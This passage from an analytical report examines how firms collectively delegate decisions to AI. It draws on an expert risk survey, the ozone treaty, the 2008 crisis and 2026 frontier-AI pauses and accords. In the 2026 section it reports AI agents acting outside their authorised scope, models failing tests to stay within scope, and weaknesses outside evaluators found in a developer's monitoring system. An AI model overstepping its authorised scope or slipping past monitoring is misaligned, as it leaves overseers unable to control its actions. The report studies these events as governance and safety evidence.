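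One of the 24 was loss of human agency, which the survey defined as people delegating key decisions to AI systems, or AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. It might leave people disempowered, unable to shape their lives, or mentally weaker. Almost half of the panel, 127 people, said they had expertise in it.

The panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and organisations made cost-effective efforts to prevent it. Only five risks stayed above 10% in that case. Loss of agency was not one of them, so its figure lies between about 5% and 10%. The panel expected more severe harm from all 24 risks if nobody made additional efforts.

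This does not measure the chance that a distributed attempt will fail. A catastrophe in the survey meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Some of those outcomes might be permanent, but a country can lose $100 billion and recover. The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, including finance, civil rights and democratic norms, but not people's ability to correct what they have started. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found it easier to picture a catastrophe from a weapon than from a slow social change. The survey's five-year period is also short for a slow change, and a point of no return could fall within it with the harm coming later.

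The numbers may be too high for other reasons. Experts volunteered for the study and rated the risks in their own fields, and they may worry about those risks more than most people do. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

The written comments are in some ways more informative. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10% without extra efforts and 5% with them, partly because of gradual disempowerment, which the expert thought cheap safeguards seldom address. Another expected the risk to be neglected for the next five years, when people might still be able to avoid the worst outcomes. That expert imagined millions of AI agents interacting in unforeseen ways while people depended on them too heavily to "just turn it off". This resembles the situation of the ten thousand firms in their fourth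 year, but it is one person's reasoning, with no data behind it.

The panel fairly consistently assigned most of the responsibility for the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It considered AI users and the affected public the most vulnerable, but only minimally to moderately responsible. Individual comments on loss of agency differed more. One expert held users primarily responsible because they do the delegating, and hoped for better education in how to use AI. Another held developers primarily responsible because they set the constraints within which everyone else decides.

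Both have a point, and both positions fit the survey's definition of responsibility, which combined a duty to act, the ability to act, and a causal part in the harm. In a distributed attempt, a party can have one of these without the others. The ten thousand owners cause the danger together, but each adds almost nothing to it. The ministry could stop it with a rule, although it dropped no signature itself. The developer may have built a system that works as advertised. An average score for each group can't show which of the three someone lacks, and Saeri and colleagues say they did not separate them. They also warn that when responsibility is spread over many actors, it can end up with none of them.

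The panel rated competitive dynamics separately, putting the chance of catastrophe at 16.6% without extra efforts and 7% with them. That is one of the largest falls for any risk. The experts may have thought competition unusually easy to control, or the fall may be large only because the starting figure was high. The survey defined competitive dynamics as a race between AI developers or states, so it did not cover a wholesaler who drops sign-off to keep her customers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, argues that binding rules would make safety less costly for competing developers. The same could be true for competing wholesalers.

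The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of its employees are contributing authors. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank had no influence on the analysis. Nine of the 272 panel members worked for leading AI companies, probably too few to make much difference. The larger limitation is that the study measures opinion. If the experts were wrong about how fast firms delegate, another round of discussion might not reveal it.

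### What nobody counts

None of these sources adds up delegation across firms, and there seems to be no public statistic that does. This is partly because they count different things that can't be added together, such as coding sessions with automatic approval, unreviewed pull requests and petrol prices set by software. Each actor also sees only its own part of the total, as the comparison of users, firms, developers and regulators showed.

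It would be useful to pick a type of decision where a shared failure would be serious, such as large orders for medicine, and count how many are made without a person who could have stopped them. A single total for the whole economy is less useful and may not be worth pursuing. The count should be reported alongside the share of all such decisions, because the two can grow at different rates. At the software company, the share of pull requests without human review rose about threefold, from 11% to 32%, while the number of unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold. The number matters more if every unreviewed change carries its own small risk, but the share may matter more if people have to step in during a crisis, because it reflects how much of the system they still handle.

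Such a count would also have to record which firms rely on the same model, since those firms could all make the same mistake at once.

Some of this could be done without asking firms anything. Economists have inferred which petrol stations had adopted pricing software from how quickly their prices changed, and researchers could look for missing human checks in a similar way. If a wholesaler answers every large order within two seconds, including on Sunday nights, no person is reading the orders first. Slow answers are weaker evidence that a person is, because software can be set to delay its replies. With such data from several thousand firms, researchers could see whether a firm's response times fall sharply soon after its closest rival's do. That would be a much better measure of competitive pressure than managers' own accounts, as long as the researchers could rule out that both firms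 had bought the same new product in the same month.

The largest gap is in data on how often people bring human checks back. Suppose a register shows 2,000 more wholesalers without sign-off at the end of a year than at the start. Perhaps 2,000 dropped it and nobody restored it, or perhaps 3,000 dropped it and 1,000 restored it. In the second case, many firms evidently can still go back and have found a reason to. The register would be the same in both cases, but the point of no return is probably much closer in the first. The software company's figures have this limitation too, because a falling share of human review could hide teams that had tried automatic approval and given it up.

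Limited evidence suggests that firms and people sometimes reverse delegation. Klarna went back to hiring people after its customer service got worse, and Tomašev and colleagues note that people can quickly withdraw their trust in automation after an unexpected error. Both involve visible failures, but the dangerous kind of delegation may produce no visible failures until late. To find out how reversible delegation is, researchers would have to follow the same firms for several years and record every check that a firm drops or restores. For each restored check, they would also have to record whether the firm had to hire anyone to restore it and how many customers it lost by doing so.

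## Cases in which many parties did or did not hold back

No one has followed enough firms for long enough to know how often they bring human checks back. But other industries have had to decide whether to give up something profitable that endangered everyone, and we know how some of those decisions turned out. Governments and chemical companies stopped in time to protect the ozone layer, while lenders and banks carried on until the 2008 financial crisis. The companies that build the most capable AI models spent much of 2026 deciding whether to slow down, and are still deciding. In each case we can ask what the danger was, who recognised it, who could refuse, and what enabled or prevented joint restraint.

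### The ozone layer

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because the chemicals hardly react with anything. For the same reason, CFCs last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine is not used up when it destroys ozone, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

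Each can of CFC spray added almost nothing to the danger, and most of the harm would come decades later. Even so, some people acted solely on the prediction that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, some manufacturers switched to other propellants, and the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. World CFC production fell for a few years, which delayed the harm, but the danger remained because production rose again as demand grew for refrigeration, foam and solvents.

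DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in the mid-1970s to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they threatened health. It also looked for substitutes, but cut back the search around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would have cost more than CFCs, so nobody would have bought them unless a rule made everyone switch.

In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No one had predicted this. A NASA satellite had recorded similarly low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Governments signed an ozone treaty two years later. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, denied in his 1991 book *Ozone Diplomacy* that the ozone hole had frightened them into signing. Scientists had not yet established what caused the hole, he wrote, so the delegates worked from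 forecasts of a gradual worldwide loss. The hole must have helped keep the public interested, but Benedick's account suggests that governments can sometimes agree to act on a slow trend.

It helped that few parties had to agree. Roughly twenty chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. The United States also had good reason to act even if nobody else did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports US government estimates that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer, would be $1,373 billion if it acted alone and $3,575 billion if other countries joined. These estimates may be imprecise, but they put the benefits of acting alone at about 65 times the cost. The United States was like the merged firm in the earlier model, which keeps its checks because it bears so much of the loss itself.

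Other countries had less to gain by acting alone, and their producers could have taken over the markets that American companies gave up. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 addressed this by committing industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and giving developing countries ten more years. It also took effect only once at least eleven countries, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. This protected early members from holding back while most of the world did not, without giving any small country the veto it would have had if every signature were required.

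Members also had to stop buying CFCs, and later products that contained them, from countries outside the treaty. A country that exported refrigerators could no longer gain by staying out, because it would lose its customers. The more countries joined, the more an outsider lost. In terms of the two-firm example, the trade measures turned a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a coordination game.

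The treaty also gave chemical companies a reason to want substitutes. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if the market justified the expense, and the treaty created that market by restricting cheap CFCs. In 1988 the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. It was giving up a declining product and hoped to sell a more expensive one, so stopping cost it less than it might appear. Governments later tightened the treaty to a full phase-out, and every country eventually joined.

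Delegation across an economy would be much harder to monitor than CFCs, because CFC emissions from all sources collect in the atmosphere, where scientists can measure the total. In 2018, researchers noticed that one banned CFC was declining more slowly than it should have been, and others later traced much of the excess to eastern China, although no government had reported any production. No similar measurement would show that ten thousand wholesalers had stopped signing their orders and left them to AI.

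The ozone case also differs in that the substitute worked as well as the original. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, so households hardly noticed the change. Requiring a human signature slows an order, and no one has found a way to order within seconds and still give a person time to object. There was also more time to protect the ozone layer. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover only around the 2060s, but the damage begins to heal once emissions stop, whereas wholesalers don't regain the clerks they dismissed just by ending the dismissals.

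### The financial crisis of 2008

The 2008 financial crisis grew out of many ordinary decisions about American home loans. A lender approved a loan, usually in order to sell it. A bank pooled thousands of these loans and sold securities that paid investors from the borrowers' repayments, and a rating agency judged how safe each security was. In 2006 the rating agency Moody's gave its highest rating to about thirty mortgage-related securities every working day, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating that year. When house prices fell across the country, banks that had borrowed most of the money they invested took heavy losses, and other institutions stopped lending to them.

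Many people had noticed that something was wrong. Between 2000 and 2007, some 11,000 property appraisers signed a petition saying that lenders were pressing them to overstate home values. Executives at Countrywide, one of the largest lenders, recognised in 2004 that many of its loans could have "catastrophic consequences", but the company kept making them. Most of these people, though, could see only their own part of the market. An appraiser who knew that a particular house was overvalued could not know how many banks would fail if a million houses were.

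Some investors understood the wider danger and bet against mortgages. Banks used the other side of those bets to create new securities, so that several investors could lose money on the same home loan. Goldman Sachs alone sold $73 billion of such securities in about three years. The few people who saw the danger therefore added to the total risk, because they could make more money from a collapse than from trying to prevent one.

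Firms that saw the risk kept going largely because they expected to lose business to rivals if they stopped. Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup, told the commission that no single bank could credibly withdraw from the market for corporate takeover loans, which was booming alongside mortgages. Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, recalls in his memoir *On the Brink* that Prince asked regulators in June 2007 whether they could order the banks not to take these risks. Prince would not hold back alone, but he apparently would have welcomed a rule that bound every bank. His position is close to an answer to the question a survey might put to wholesalers, which is whether they would hold back if others did too.

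Brokers and traders had much less reason to want a rule, because they received their fees and bonuses immediately, while the losses came later and often fell on someone else. The commission mentions a Wall Street abbreviation, IBGYBG, for "I'll be gone, you'll be gone". People who thought this way did not secretly prefer joint restraint, so their part in the crisis was not a coordination failure as this report uses the term.

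The Federal Reserve could have restricted risky lending across the whole market. A 1994 law let it set standards for mortgage lending, and one of its board members, Edward Gramlich, urged closer supervision of risky lenders several years before the crash. But the Fed did not adopt strong rules until July 2008, when most of the bad loans already existed. The commission's majority cited this failure prominently in arguing that the crisis was avoidable.

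Four of the ten commissioners disagreed with the majority. Three of them, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, pointed out that several European countries had housing bubbles too, despite different regulators and rules. They put more weight on a worldwide flood of cheap credit. They also distinguished two ways banks fail together. In contagion, one bank's failure damages others it deals with. In a common shock, unconnected banks fail at the same time because they all made the same bet, in this case on housing. For the wholesalers, limiting how much their systems trade with each other could reduce contagion but would not protect them from a common shock if they all rented a model with the same fault.

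The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy. He argued that official targets for lending to poorer borrowers pushed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that bought home loans, to accept riskier loans, and that this practice spread through the market. The majority thought the two companies had mostly followed Wall Street. In 2005, Fannie Mae's managers discussed whether to keep their standards or follow a market in which they were falling behind, and they took on more risk over the next few years. That decision is consistent with either view. A rule for all lenders would have relieved the pressure if it came from competition, but if it came from the government, the authority best able to impose restraint was encouraging the risk.

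The crisis shows more clearly than any laboratory game that competent people can see a shared danger and carry on. But it was not a critical try, because the banking system got another chance, even though a great many families lost their homes. Congress authorised $700 billion to support the financial system, the Federal Reserve lent even more, and regulators later made banks hold more capital. That recovery depended on a central bank that could create money within hours. A country that had delegated its supply chain might have no equivalent rescuer, because no ministry can produce several thousand experienced order clerks in a week.

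### Frontier AI in 2026

The leaders of the few companies that build the most capable AI models worry that the models will escape human control, and that AI will become so useful in building its own successors that safety research falls behind. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

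A commitment to pause only while in the lead looks reasonable for one company but works badly when every company adopts it. If two developers are level, neither pauses. If one is ahead, it can pause only until the other catches up. At best, the rule holds the leader to the pace of the company in second place, and it offers the least protection when the race is closest.

Yet both companies held back several times later in the year. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account of its preparations for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the measures the companies took that summer. In TIME, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported OpenAI's August pause, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covers the pause that ended on 1 October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported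 that OpenAI had also shelved a release planned for that month.

| When in 2026 | What the company held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI: internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its "critical" level of cyber risk |
| August | OpenAI: some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Agents had acted outside their authorised scope |
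| August | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Agents had acted outside their authorised scope |
| September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models, until 1 October | An agent had acted outside its authorised scope |
| Late September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
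| November | Anthropic: the main training of its next flagship model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI used its September pause to strengthen its defences and have teams of agents test them. But it remained unclear after the pause whether its monitoring was adequate. The Straits Times reported that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

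### The letter, the essay and the replies

The companies' own staff have the best view of this danger. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company staff, called for a slower pace, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, links to it in his September essay. An employee who resigns in protest may achieve no more than the wholesaler who turns orders away, because the company can hire someone else. She has more influence if people like her are hard to replace. Amodei claims that recruits have changed his competitors' behaviour. He asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible where a few hundred researchers have many job offers.

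In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was improving drastically faster because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and agents at OpenAI had acted outside their authorised scope. He feared that more capable agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. He wanted developers to take long enough to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want to halt training.

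He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The wholesalers, like anyone dealing with a slow process, face a difficult trade-off. If they stop early, they have little to study, but if they wait for better evidence, they may no longer be able to stop.

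Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would admit independent evaluators and give them much the same access as its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, their governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and that he supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

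Rivals quickly agreed in principle. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already told a staff meeting about the idea of a voluntary pause with other developers, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. He now promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive, but that the American and Chinese governments both rejected a slowdown.

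Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding a model would still let its developer use it to build the next one, which is Amodei's first worry. But it would limit delegation by ordinary firms more than a slowdown in research would, because they cannot hand decisions to a model they cannot buy.

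By the end of November, both companies had gone further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a US law based on five principles, including embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. It said that OpenAI's September pause had weakened its competitive position, and that it had paused without knowing what standards its rivals applied. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

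A shared measure would make it easier for rivals to see who had stopped. But perplexity measures a model's ability, and a firm can delegate far more this year than last while using the same model. The agreed limit could also help developers coordinate but still be far from the real danger threshold.

Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first reason is about coordination. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. If Amodei would still say no, his refusal to stop is a considered preference that no agreement with rivals would change. By contrast, he says that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for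 safety work without making them give up their commercial advantage.

Mowshowitz also thinks that companies have only partly kept their commitment to embedded evaluators. They have let evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, do not give them the full access of an employee. This weakens any future agreement on pace, because companies would rely on those evaluators to tell them whether rivals were keeping their promises.

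### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results.

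Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies still had some reason to take it seriously, because the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into several AI developers and a new federal task force was considering how existing liability law might apply to them.

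According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed the accord later agreed, on 3 December, to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day. It is too early to tell whether they will keep to this timetable. Even if they do, the announced commitments cover how a company monitors its own models, and do not limit the pace of development or what customers delegate to those models. Under a Montreal Protocol of this kind, producers would have promised to inspect their factories for leaks, with no limit on the CFCs they sold.

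### Washington and Beijing

The two governments that rejected a slowdown did agree to talk. In September, Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) reported that a first meeting would take place by November. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue now existed. Bessent also described a direct channel for each country to promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Bessent made the remarks publicly.

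Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported Xi as saying the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the military agreement. Trump said the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI.

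This understanding is closer to the subject of delegation than anything else in the 2026 record, because it concerns which decisions stay with people. It also shows how hard such a limit is to define. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear rules about which decisions must remain in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds adds nothing to the decision, despite being involved in it. Neither government could easily tell whether the other's officers were doing this, and each would fear being slower than the other.

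### Could one company still refuse?

The record supports the claim that a single company can still stop its own work despite competitive pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so more than once, and OpenAI did so without any assurance that others would follow. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading on the Nasdaq, when one might expect it to be especially eager to please investors.

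The pauses were short, however, and mostly partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and that Amodei expects this research to make up for some of the lost time. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, with more than a hundred other employees to follow, and it will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. These steps make the delay more than symbolic, but if Anthropic's abilities would otherwise double every year, six weeks would leave them at about 92% of where they would have been, a loss that a leading company can absorb once.

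Anthropic's other new measure could delay it more over time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and that the wait could grow. If Anthropic produces two such models a year and the full wait delays each successor, after three years it would be 84 days behind a rival that never waited. Critch worried about this kind of continuing slowdown, which Anthropic will find harder to bear alone than a single delay.

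None of this shows that a single company can lower total delegation. There is no public data on how much work customers moved to other developers during the pauses, or on whether they delegated any less. Customers could also keep using the models they already had. The pauses may have held back training, if rivals did not speed up in response, but as far as anyone can tell they did not change how much was delegated across the economy.

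Amodei seems to accept that voluntary restraint has limits, and argues that only a law can make every developer comply. Competition law makes it risky for developers to agree privately on pace, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he wants governments to help arrange discussions about it and grant limited exemptions. Unlike the chemical companies, which had a treaty to make their rivals stop too, AI developers have only voluntary promises.

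### What set off the pauses

The second claim is that companies held back after particular events or threshold findings, not because delegation had slowly grown. Five of the six rows in the table fit this claim. In each of these, the company had discovered that its own agents had exceeded their authorised scope, had seen a model do so in tests, or could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold the company had set beforehand. Each finding also concerned a particular company's model, so that company faced the embarrassment and possible liability, and was able to do something about it.

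Anthropic's November delay is the exception. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it, and that the company wanted stronger safeguards before training its next generation of models. The summer's events may still have influenced the decision, since he had cited them in September, but his first reason then was the growing part that AI plays in building AI. That trend is a form of delegation, as researchers hand more of their own work to their models, and the 14-day wait responds to it directly. The second claim is therefore false as a general statement about what companies will do.

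No developer has said that it slowed down because its customers were checking less of what AI did for them. Anthropic can measure the growth of delegation among its own staff and change the rules quickly, but it has much less information about customers such as wholesalers and no authority over their staff. Among company leaders, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has come closest to naming the wider problem, though he did not announce that Meta would stop selling any product. According to VOA, he wrote in November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that researchers would have to depart from the default path to avoid one.

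Most of the institutions that governments and companies created in 2026 also need a specific incident to act on. A hotline between Washington and Beijing is useful when one side has a problem to report to the other, and an auditor can establish whether an agent entered a system without permission. When a firm stops reading its orders, there is no incident to report or investigate, because the firm has authorised the change and the software is working properly.

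The cases also differ greatly in how many parties would have to agree. Two companies account for all the pauses in the table, and six signed the accord. Their decisions concern large, expensive training runs that start on a known date, and hundreds of employees would notice if one went ahead in secret. In the ten-thousand-firm case, about eight firms drop human sign-off on an average working day, and they can do it with last year's model. During a six-week delay at a leading developer, another 240 firms would probably drop it.
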